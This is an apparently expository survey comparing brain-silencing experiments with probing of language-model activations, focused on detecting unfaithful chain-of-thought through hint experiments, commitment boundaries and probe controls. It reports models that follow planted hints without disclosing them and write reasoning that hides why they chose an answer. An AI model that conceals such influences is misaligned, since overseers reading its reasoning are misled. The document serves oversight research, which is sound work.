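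The model can also reproduce the data if the brain relies on VIP too much. In this version the noise in the two areas is independent, and each area provides its own estimate of the direction. Errors in MSTd's estimate have a variance of about 15, and errors in VIP's have a variance of about 45. The brain combines the estimates with weights that add up to 1, and the variance of the result is

15 × (weight on MSTd)² + 45 × (weight on VIP)²

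The weights that the researchers inferred give VIP slightly more influence than MSTd, although its estimate is much noisier. Putting their rounded figures into the formula gives the following:

| Condition | Weight on MSTd | Weight on VIP | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both areas working | 0.44 | 0.56 | about 17 |
| VIP silenced | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| MSTd silenced | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Best possible weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 11 |

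VIP supplies more than half of the estimate here, yet silencing it barely changes performance. The brain loses some useful information, but it also stops overweighting a noisy source, and the two effects roughly cancel. This assumes that the readout gives MSTd the full weight once VIP is silent, which fits the observation that the monkeys stayed unbiased.

If the first version is right and the brain overweights VIP, partially silencing it should improve the monkeys' judgements, because the weights would pass through their best values as they fell to zero. If the second is right and the brain mostly ignores VIP, partial silencing should make little difference. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues prefer the second version, because the first implies that the brain throws away nearly all the information in these areas. They also allow that VIP may have no influence at all and that a third area may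 contribute.

The correlations could also come from feedback. If a decision made elsewhere feeds back into an area, that area's activity will predict the decision without having caused it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* separates sensory signals from choice signals in the same two areas, and raises the possibility that choice probabilities come from such top-down signals. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues reply that simple feedback can't explain the correlations in VIP, which are two to three times larger than it would produce.

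In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) found a choice signal that persisted after they silenced the neurons around it. They recorded local field potentials in MT and another visual area, V4, of four monkeys. These voltages reflect the combined activity of many cells, including input from elsewhere. Muscimol stopped the local neurons from firing, but the voltages continued at lower power. Fluctuations between 30 and 70 Hz predicted the monkeys' choices about as well after the drug as before, with choice probabilities of 0.521 and 0.526, both slightly but reliably above the chance level of 0.5. Since the silenced neurons could not send anything on, this signal must have reflected activity elsewhere.

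The score for faster fluctuations, between 70 and 150 Hz, fell from 0.521 to chance. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal role. It is weak evidence for one, because these fluctuations closely follow local firing and would disappear with it whether or not other areas used that firing. The monkeys' worse performance after the drug is better evidence that they needed something from MT and V4.

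### Removing every combination of units

The mice with two interchangeable motor areas show why removing one part at a time can mislead. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used a more thorough method on a simulated network, where they could remove any combination of units. The network had 36 internal units, and they trained its output layer to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers.

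They measure a unit's contribution by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the network's output when the unit is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the units one at a time. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either unit A or unit B is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either unit alone changes nothing. But whichever unit is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

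With 36 units there are about 69 billion possible groups, so the researchers tested a sample of them. They calculated each unit's contribution at every time step and compared it with the unit's activity. The two rose and fell together for some units, moved in opposite directions for others, and were unrelated for the rest. One unit's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the output was large. Later parts of the network can greatly amplify a small signal or shrink a large one.

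Fakhar and colleagues showed that the size and shape of a unit's activity, even when recorded perfectly, are a poor guide to how the unit contributes to the output. They did not train probes, so this gap is different from the one between decoding and use.

### Brains and language models as objects of intervention

Researchers can intervene on a language model far more precisely than on a brain. Muscimol silences all the neurons it reaches, whatever information they carry, so even the large effect of silencing MT doesn't show which of MT's signals the monkeys needed. In a language model, researchers can read and set every number in every activation, so they can change an activation along a probe's direction, at one layer and one token, and leave the rest of it unchanged.

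Researchers can repeat a language model's run exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, by using the same prompt and the same random choices. If the output changes after an intervention, the intervention caused the change. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, had to compare sessions that typically took place a day apart. To measure how much the monkeys' behavior varied without silencing, they also ran sessions with salt water or a sham infusion, and 16 pairs of sessions with no treatment.

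Complete access would also help with the problem Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues faced. Two opposite accounts fitted the data because nobody had measured the correlations between VIP and MSTd. In a language model, researchers can calculate the correlations between any two sets of activations and test partial removal directly.

Exact repetition has a drawback for probing, however. Katz and colleagues could hold the picture constant because neurons fire differently each time. A language model's activations on a fixed prompt are identical across runs until it samples different tokens. A probe's training examples therefore always differ in their text, and the probe may detect that difference instead of the labeled property.

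The model's weights normally stay fixed during an experiment, which rules out the kind of learning between sessions that Jeurissen and colleagues observed. But faster compensation is still possible, because later layers may have another copy of the deleted information. A model that continues to write may also recompute it, since the question and the earlier reasoning are still in its input. So a null result after removal is open to much the same objection as the null result in LIP.

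An impairment after silencing doesn't prove that the silenced tissue performed the impaired function, because damage to one part of the brain can disrupt distant parts that depended on its input. Jeurissen and colleagues mention this as the counterpart of their warning about null results. In a language model, the corresponding risk is that the edited activation is off-distribution. Repeating the run does not help, because the model will reproduce the same artificial response every time.

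## Labelling unfaithful reasoning with counterfactual tests

Training a probe for faithfulness requires labeled examples, but researchers can't label them from the transcripts alone, because unfaithful reasoning can look exactly like faithful reasoning. They often use counterfactual tests instead, which compare a model's answers with and without some change, as the hint experiments do. A detector trained on these labels can be no better a measure of faithfulness than the test that produced them.

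Counterfactual tests can establish something causal, for instance that a hint changed an answer. But a probe trained on the results could rely on a signal that accompanies the hint's influence and plays no part in it. Similarly, an allergist tests for a pollen allergy by intervening, pricking the patient's skin with pollen. A classifier could learn to predict the results from who carries tissues, even though taking away the tissues would have no effect on the allergy.

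Even with perfect labels, decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to detect the carries in multi-digit additions from the activations of Olmo-3, an openly available model. The labels contained no errors, because arithmetic determines every carry, and the probes could decode the carries. Dalton then replaced activations with ones from a matching problem that had the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, the model never gave the answer that the new carry implied. The model may still use the carries, since the replacement may have missed the right layer or tokens, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

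### Hinted and unhinted pairs

Mirtaheri and Belkin, whose probes beat a monitor that read the reasoning, used pairs of prompts to label their examples. They tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already chosen the option.

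Suppose the model answers A when there is no hint. Its answers to the hinted prompts then fall into three classes:

| Hint points to | Answer with the hint | Class |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option |
| B | A | Resistant: the model kept its own answer |
| A | A | Aligned: the hint agreed with the model's own answer |

The model could also switch to some other option, but this was uncommon.

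Comparing the model's answer with the hint is enough to identify a resistant case. Motivated and aligned cases are harder to tell apart, because both end in the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained one probe on the activation just before the first word of reasoning and another on the activation at the end. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded transcripts containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the remaining reasoning did not name its source.

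The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the hinted prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and scored how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. The probe that ran before any reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as the monitor did with the whole transcript. The probe that ran after the reasoning beat the monitor clearly on Qwen and Gemma, and slightly on Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to pick out motivated cases in advance from all the others, including resistant ones, and got AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

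The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples while the monitor had only instructions. The probes were also nonlinear, and these usually did better than linear ones. But a nonlinear probe's success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's that later layers could extract the same information in one step.

A larger problem is that the classes differ in more than the hint's influence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right without a hint, and is equally likely to follow a hint towards a right or a wrong option. An aligned answer is one the model would have given anyway, so 20% of aligned answers are wrong. A motivated answer replaces one that was usually right, so about 93% of motivated answers are wrong. A detector that used only whether the final answer was wrong would separate the classes with an AUROC of about 0.87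 (counting ties as half). A probe with a similar score might therefore be detecting signs of a wrong answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin do note that models may process hints towards the correct answer differently from misleading ones.

They also trained probes to predict which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. They were less accurate for Llama, but still well above chance. Accuracy remained high even when the model chose a different option from the hinted one, so decoding the hinted option does not show that it determined the answer. A model that resists the hint might still use the information, perhaps to consider the option and reject it, but an overseer would be worried about the hint determining the answer.

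In one setting, Mirtaheri and Belkin decoded the hint at points throughout the chain of thought. In Qwen's layer 20, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and was back at 95% near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. This is possible, since the hint stays in the prompt and the model can retrieve it at any time. But the model also has to choose among the options at the end, which might make information about all of them easier to decode.

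### What one run per prompt does to the labels

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each prompt once with greedy decoding, so the model always wrote its most probable next token. The label "motivated" therefore depends on comparing two single runs.

This test can label a run motivated even when the hint has no effect. Suppose a model that samples its tokens at random chooses B in 40% of runs, whether or not a hint points to B. In 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs, the model will choose something else without the hint and B with it, and the researchers will label the second run motivated. Greedy decoding makes the label repeatable but does not solve the problem. If two tokens are almost equally probable, any added sentence can change which one the model picks, and therefore the reasoning that follows, even if the model gives the sentence's advice no weight.

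Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, measured how unreliable such labels are when models sample. They took problems that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the transcripts in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they ran the same problems again with no hint. Llama solved 59% of them in a single attempt, so it could often reach the hinted answer without the hint. Llama failed both of two attempts on only 25% of its problems, and Qwen on only 29%. The error rate for greedy labels may well be different, but it can't be estimated from one greedy run per prompt.

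If label errors are random, their effect on a detector's score is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of supposed positives that are really negative, and *b* the share of supposed negatives that are really positive. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a detector's true AUROC is 0.9, and 30% of the positive labels are wrong but none of the negative labels are, its measured AUROC is 0.78. A good detector can therefore get a mediocre score. But the false positives are unlikely to be random, because accidental switches happen mostly on questions where the model is unsure. A probe that detects uncertainty will predict both the accidental switches and many of the real ones, so its score may be too high.

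When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the switches on problems that the model had failed in both fresh attempts, the probe's AUROC rose from about 0.75 to 0.82 for Llama, although they split the data differently for the two figures. It hardly changed for Qwen. They consider the increase consistent with cleaner labels. However, the comparison transcripts came from problems that the models had solved without help, so the stricter rule also widened the gap in difficulty between the two groups. The comparison is also imprecise because only 47 of Llama's 185 switches and 20 of Qwen's 70 met the rule.

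Running every prompt many times gives a good estimate of a hint's effect on a question, but only a probability that the hint changed the answer in any one transcript. Suppose a model chooses B in 30% of runs without the hint and in 70% with it. If the hint never turns the model away from B, it accounts for (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 57%, of the hinted runs that end in B. The other 43% would have ended in B anyway, and we can't tell from the answers which runs those are.

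Other studies use protections that take less effort. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) takes the rate at which a model follows a hint without disclosing it, and subtracts the rate at which it gives the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive in all eleven models tested, so chance does not explain all the concealed hint-following. The subtraction corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a random change of answer is much less likely to match the hint than on a question with four options. It also uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, with hints towards wrong answers.

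Some design choices make the labels less accurate. Young ran each question once without a hint and compared that run with six types of hint, so a single unrepresentative run could produce several wrong labels. A token limit can also distort the labels. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens made it look as if extended thinking protected a model from committing to a wrong answer. The researchers read 35 transcripts with no recorded commitment and found that 31 had stopped mid-thought. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent protection disappeared. Mirtaheri and Belkin may have had some of the same trouble, because their limit was 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model such as Qwen-3-8B.

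### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left the prompt alone and intervened on the reasoning text. Boppana and colleagues had already decoded models' answers from activations before the text stated them. Scalena and colleagues wanted to distinguish a passing guess from a final one. They labeled each transcript with a version of Lanham and colleagues' cutting test:

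1. Cut the reasoning off after each sentence.
2. Add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to answer.
3. Record the answer and the model's confidence in it, measured by the probability of the first token.
4. Compare the answer with the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

The threshold is halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it. A sentence is labelled "no-guess" if the model's confidence after it is below the threshold. Above the threshold, the label is "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the model's final answer and "mid-guess" if it does not. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most.

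The important finding is that the boundary is sharp, since every transcript has a largest rise and therefore a boundary. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary also came well before the end of the reasoning, after 13% to 23% of it for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to predict the three stages from activations. On held-out mathematics problems, the gpt-oss-20b probe detected the boundary at or shortly after the right sentence in 92% of transcripts and fired too early in 6%. The Gemma 4 probe detected it in 62% and missed it completely in 25%. Probes trained on these problems also worked on logic puzzles and science questions, often just as well. Scalena and colleagues call the stages linearly decodable, but they didn't quite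 show this, because their probe combines several recent sentences and includes a nonlinear step.

The labels also mean less than the word "commitment" suggests. At the cut, a mid-guess and a final-guess are both confident answers, and they differ only in what the model later concludes. The probe predicts whether the current guess will survive, which it could do even if the model had no internal record that it has finished deliberating. Harding's test for "the answer is already decided" would check for such a record. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the added phrase may push the model to commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept considering.

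*Drop the Act* (2026) makes labels in a similar way to measure what it calls temporal faithfulness, which is about whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. This is separate from whether the written steps are logically valid and from whether they caused the answer. A short invalid proof can therefore do better on this measure than a valid proof followed by a long restatement.

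Scalena and colleagues go further than this when they describe the reasoning after the boundary as "epiphenomenal". An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own, as a locomotive's whistle does nothing to move the train. They tested the description on gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from a hard mathematics competition, by adding or subtracting up to 5 from randomly chosen numbers in the reasoning. In one condition they kept the full text and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. The model's original answer survived at these rates:

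| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. But when half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, even though the text before the boundary was intact and was enough to produce the original answer. So the later reasoning can affect the answer when it is present, even though it is dispensable in the sense that the model gives the same answer without it.

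However, corrupted arithmetic is unusual text, and it might mislead a model that would have ignored the original passage. The 28% therefore shows that the later text can affect the answer, not that it did so in the original run. The comparison between the two columns is also uneven, because the model had a clean copy of the reasoning to fall back on only when the later numbers were corrupted. "Usually redundant" would be more accurate than "epiphenomenal", and Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It may affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions, which they did not measure.

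Stopping a model early to save computation only requires that the remaining reasoning be redundant. Stopping gpt-oss-20b as soon as the probe predicted a final guess preserved 89% of its accuracy and used 39% fewer reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row preserved 98% and used 26% fewer. An overseer who wants to ignore everything after the boundary would need stronger evidence than redundancy.

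The results also depend on which transcripts received labels. Scalena and colleagues dropped those in which the model was right without any reasoning, so their figures describe problems on which reasoning helped. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what another common filter, keeping only correct answers, does to a faithfulness score. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct, and let A be 1 if the answer changes appropriately when researchers edit the reasoning. The filter changes the average of A by

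Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the model responds appropriately to the edit in 72 of those cases and in 10 of the other 20. The full score is 82%, but the score on correct answers is 72/80, or 90%. The formula gives the same gap of 8 percentage points: (0.72 − 0.82 × 0.8)/0.8 = 0.08. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, on arithmetic problems, the gap was 7.4 percentage points. A detector tested only on filtered transcripts may face a different mix of cases when it is deployed.

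### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about whether these labels are accurate and, more basically, about whether omitting a hint should count as unfaithful. Young says it should if the hint influenced the answer, whereas Zaman and Srivastava attribute many such omissions to incompleteness.

They support this by applying two other tests of faithfulness to reasoning that had left out the hint. In the first, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had depended on the text. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful examples, and in one setting it changed for 60%. In the second, they trained the model to unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without writing any reasoning. For one small Llama model, the answer changed for at least half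 of the examples that they could test this way.

These results show that the tests measure different things, but not that omitting the hint is harmless. If a model relies on an argument that a hint has shaped, and the argument never mentions the hint, the text passes the three-dots test but still misleads readers about why the model chose its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava ran a more informative experiment, in which they placed reasoning the model had written with a hint under the original question. The resulting rise in the probability of the hinted answer is the hint's indirect effect, through the text. They measured its direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in the metadata, which state the answer, whereas the indirect effect was generally larger when a pattern of black squares marked the right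 options. The reasoning omitted the hint in both cases, but it influenced the answer more in the second.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the clearest form of the direct route, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. The text then does not lead to the answer at all, so "incomplete" is a poor description of it.

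Mirtaheri and Belkin describe motivated reasoning as justifying an answer chosen in advance, but their "motivated" label establishes only that the answer changed to match the hint. The hint may have fixed the answer before the reasoning began, or it may have steered the reasoning towards that answer step by step. "Answer changed by an undisclosed hint" would be a safer name. If an overseer wants to know about undisclosed influences, much of the dispute is then irrelevant, since an omission matters to them whatever its cause. An overseer who wants to know whether the written argument produced the answer needs a different label, based on something like the direct and indirect effects.

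Deciding whether a text mentions a hint introduces its own errors. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when most texts don't mention the hint. Only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words. Pan and Pan cite a 2026 result by Young in which keyword matching gave a faithfulness score of 74.4% and a language-model judge gave 69.7% on the same data. Switching between the two methods reversed the ranking of models.

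### Hint labels compared with human judgments

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a hint experiment plants one known cue and looks for one expected change. Models also reason unfaithfully without a planted cue. For example, they sometimes answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give a plausible argument each time. A probe trained on planted hints is useful for ordinary oversight only if it also detects unfaithful reasoning that occurs without them.

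Angdembay and colleagues tested this against FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning transcripts that people have labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They first found that the human labels were closely tied to whether the answer was correct. Of the 340 transcripts labeled unfaithful, 69% had wrong answers. Labeling every transcript with a wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70, at least as high as any of the automatic faithfulness measures they tried. Only a language-model judge did better, with 0.78.

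Some of this may come from the labels, since annotators may judge reasoning more harshly when they can see that the answer is wrong. The 69% figure was 52% in an earlier version of the data. To keep correctness from inflating the scores, Angdembay and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers separately. The judge's AUROC was 0.83 on right answers but 0.68 on wrong ones, where none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance.

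The probes showed a similar division. Among wrong answers, a probe could distinguish unfaithful reasoning from honest mistakes in Llama (AUROC about 0.67). Among right answers, one could distinguish unfaithful from faithful reasoning in Qwen (AUROC 0.70). In both models, probes trained on one group did not work reliably on the other. "Unfaithful" may therefore cover at least two different internal conditions, although the samples were small enough that the probes could have missed a shared signal.

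They then compared two ways of producing training examples. In the first, they told a model the right answer and instructed it to write a convincing derivation. Probes distinguished these derivations from genuine solutions in all seven models they tried, with AUROCs as high as 0.81. But the probes they tested on the human-labeled transcripts did no better than chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something about writing a derivation on instruction.

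The second set consisted of the answers that had switched after a hint. Averaged over layers, Llama's probe reached an AUROC of 0.62 on the human-labeled transcripts with wrong answers, which was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). A probe given only the question failed on the same transcripts, so question difficulty probably does not explain the result. Qwen's probe failed when Angdembay and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems but showed a weak effect with logic questions. These results weakly support labels made with hints, while labels made by instruction had no support.

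## Checking what else the probe could be reading

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and the labeled property is only one possibility. Angdembay and colleagues' probes for invented derivations, for example, apparently learned to detect writing on instruction. It makes sense to find out which property a probe tracks before intervening on activations, because an intervention on the wrong property answers the wrong question. Researchers do this by testing other explanations for the probe's score:

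| Control | What researchers do | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Train an identical probe on randomly reassigned labels | Overlap between training and test data, or a mistaken chance level |
| Control task | Train the probe on arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorizing | A score that comes mainly from memorizing |
| Text-only classifier | Predict the label from the words, without activations | A label that simple features of the text give away |
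| Second target | Train another probe on the same activations for a rival property | A score that the rival property explains |
| Planted signal | Add a known signal to the activations and look for it | A negative result from a probe that could not have found that signal |
| Matched formats | Give both classes the same layout, length and source | A probe that detects the format |
| Harmless lookalikes | Test on examples that resemble the positives but lack the property | A probe that detects the resemblance |

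### Memorization

If researchers assign labels to questions at random, no probe can predict the labels of new questions better than chance. A score above chance therefore means the test has a fault, such as the same question appearing in both the training and test data. But this check can't show that a probe only reads information from the model rather than solving the task itself, because even a probe powerful enough to solve the task would score at chance on random labels.

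Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorizing. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

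| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 internal units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 internal units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and it could memorize almost any assignment of tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

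Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations can contain the identity of the word, so success on a control task doesn't come from the probe alone. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes of different sizes.

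A probe can also memorize whole questions, which is another reason to test it on new ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* by putting all of each question's activations in either the training set or the test set.

### What the text gives away

A language model computes its activations from text, so in principle anything in them could also be worked out from the text. The practical question is whether a simple method could do it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a baseline that always guesses the more common label and a classifier trained on the words of the question. This is a minimum requirement, since a probe that beats a word-counting classifier may still do worse than a capable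 reader.

Probes often pass these checks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different kinds of reasoning step beat the text classifiers overall in all three models. The exception was splitting a problem into parts, which the text classifier recognised slightly better from stock phrases. The study also tested one model's probes separately within each fifth of the reasoning. Their AUROC stayed above 0.91, so they were not just relying on how far the reasoning had got.

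The comparison with a text classifier also depends on which text the classifier receives. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model reasoned, the probes were only modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt. After it reasoned, they were much better, which suggests that information about the decision appears during reasoning. But the classifier received only the prompt, so that information might also be plain from the written reasoning. A faithfulness detector should be compared with a classifier or monitor that also receives the reasoning.

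### Answers decoded early in the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to argue that some written reasoning is performative, meaning that the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

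At points throughout each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- *Probe:* an attention probe takes a weighted average over the activations so far, using weights that depend on what it has learned to look for, and predicts A, B, C or D.
- *Forced answer:* the model answers from the reasoning so far, as in Lanham and colleagues' cutting test.
- *Monitor:* another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and either predicts the answer or replies that the text doesn't yet indicate one.

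On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned B more than 90% confidence from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

To measure performativity, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and averaged the difference between the curves' slopes. A rate of 0.417 roughly means that the monitor's accuracy rose by 42 percentage points more than the probe's from start to finish.

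| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means the methods improved together, which the researchers interpret as genuine reasoning. The methods could still differ in accuracy, because a constant gap would also give a rate of zero.

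As a control, they trained an identical attention probe on random labels. It was 28% accurate, about chance, compared with 88% for the real probe. They conclude that the probe reads out information and doesn't compute the answer itself. This control can't establish that, for the reason given above, but the conclusion is probably right, because a small probe trained on a few thousand questions could hardly learn enough to answer new ones in 57 subjects. The forced answers show the same pattern without any probe.

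The rates also depend on the monitor, which was instructed not to solve the question and to predict an answer only if the text clearly favored one. A monitor this cautious will lag whenever the reasoning begins by reviewing the options, whether or not the model has already settled on one.

As with Scalena and colleagues' probes, the probe could predict the final answer before the model has made up its mind. The word "performative" also implies that the model already has, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show. The reasoning seems to contain some real checking. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. However, these moments didn't reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence.

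The probe can save computation either way. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

### The option about to be written

When a model weighs several options, its reasoning names them. Just before the model writes a name, the activation must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe trained to predict the final answer might detect the upcoming name instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the option the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

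They used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and analysed only chains of thought that ended in the correct answer. From each chain, they took the activation one token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the correct one had not yet appeared. The next candidate mentioned therefore always differed from the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy for next mention (chance) | Accuracy for final answer (chance) |
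|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The final answer did become decodable just before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy had fallen back to 0.389.

A low score for the final answer could mean that the probe was too insensitive to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right candidate to Qwen's activations at three strengths and retrained the probe each time. Accuracy was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 when they added nothing. So any natural signal of this kind was weaker than the weakest one they added. But the model might encode its answer in a different direction from the vector they added.

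These results don't show that early decoding on MMLU is a mistake. When Llama had to answer the puzzles without reasoning, it scored no better than chance, and a probe at the end of the prompt found no sign of Qwen's final answer. The models had probably not worked out the answer when they named the first wrong candidate, so there was no decision for a probe to detect. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond became decodable gradually as it reasoned.

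#### The opposite result on Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues then moved closer to the original setting, with MMLU questions, a reasoning model (Qwen3-8B) and an attention probe over everything written so far. They compared how well the final answer and the next option letter mentioned could be decoded wherever the two differed. This time the final answer was easier to decode, with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23 points for the next mention.

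The comparison isn't quite even, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought while the next mention keeps changing. But two further checks suggest that the probe did detect the model's final answer. That answer was already decodable, at 40 points above the baseline, before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter. And on the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. So the probe apparently wasn't just detecting which option is correct, a possibility that easy questions can't rule out because the model usually gets them right.

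The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running both Qwen models on both tasks, but their next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles. They don't count this failure as evidence that the information was missing.

They also withheld judgment on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 because of a shuffled-label control. The next mention was again much easier to decode than the final answer. But a probe trained on shuffled labels predicted the next mention 43% of the time, when they had expected 33%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some next mentions are easy to guess without any information about the particular case.

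#### The interventions

Han and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles by moving its activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. To check the method, they applied it at the point where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion from the experiment. The steering may have failed because of the layer, strength or direction used, so the result isn't evidence that the model ignores the decoded information.

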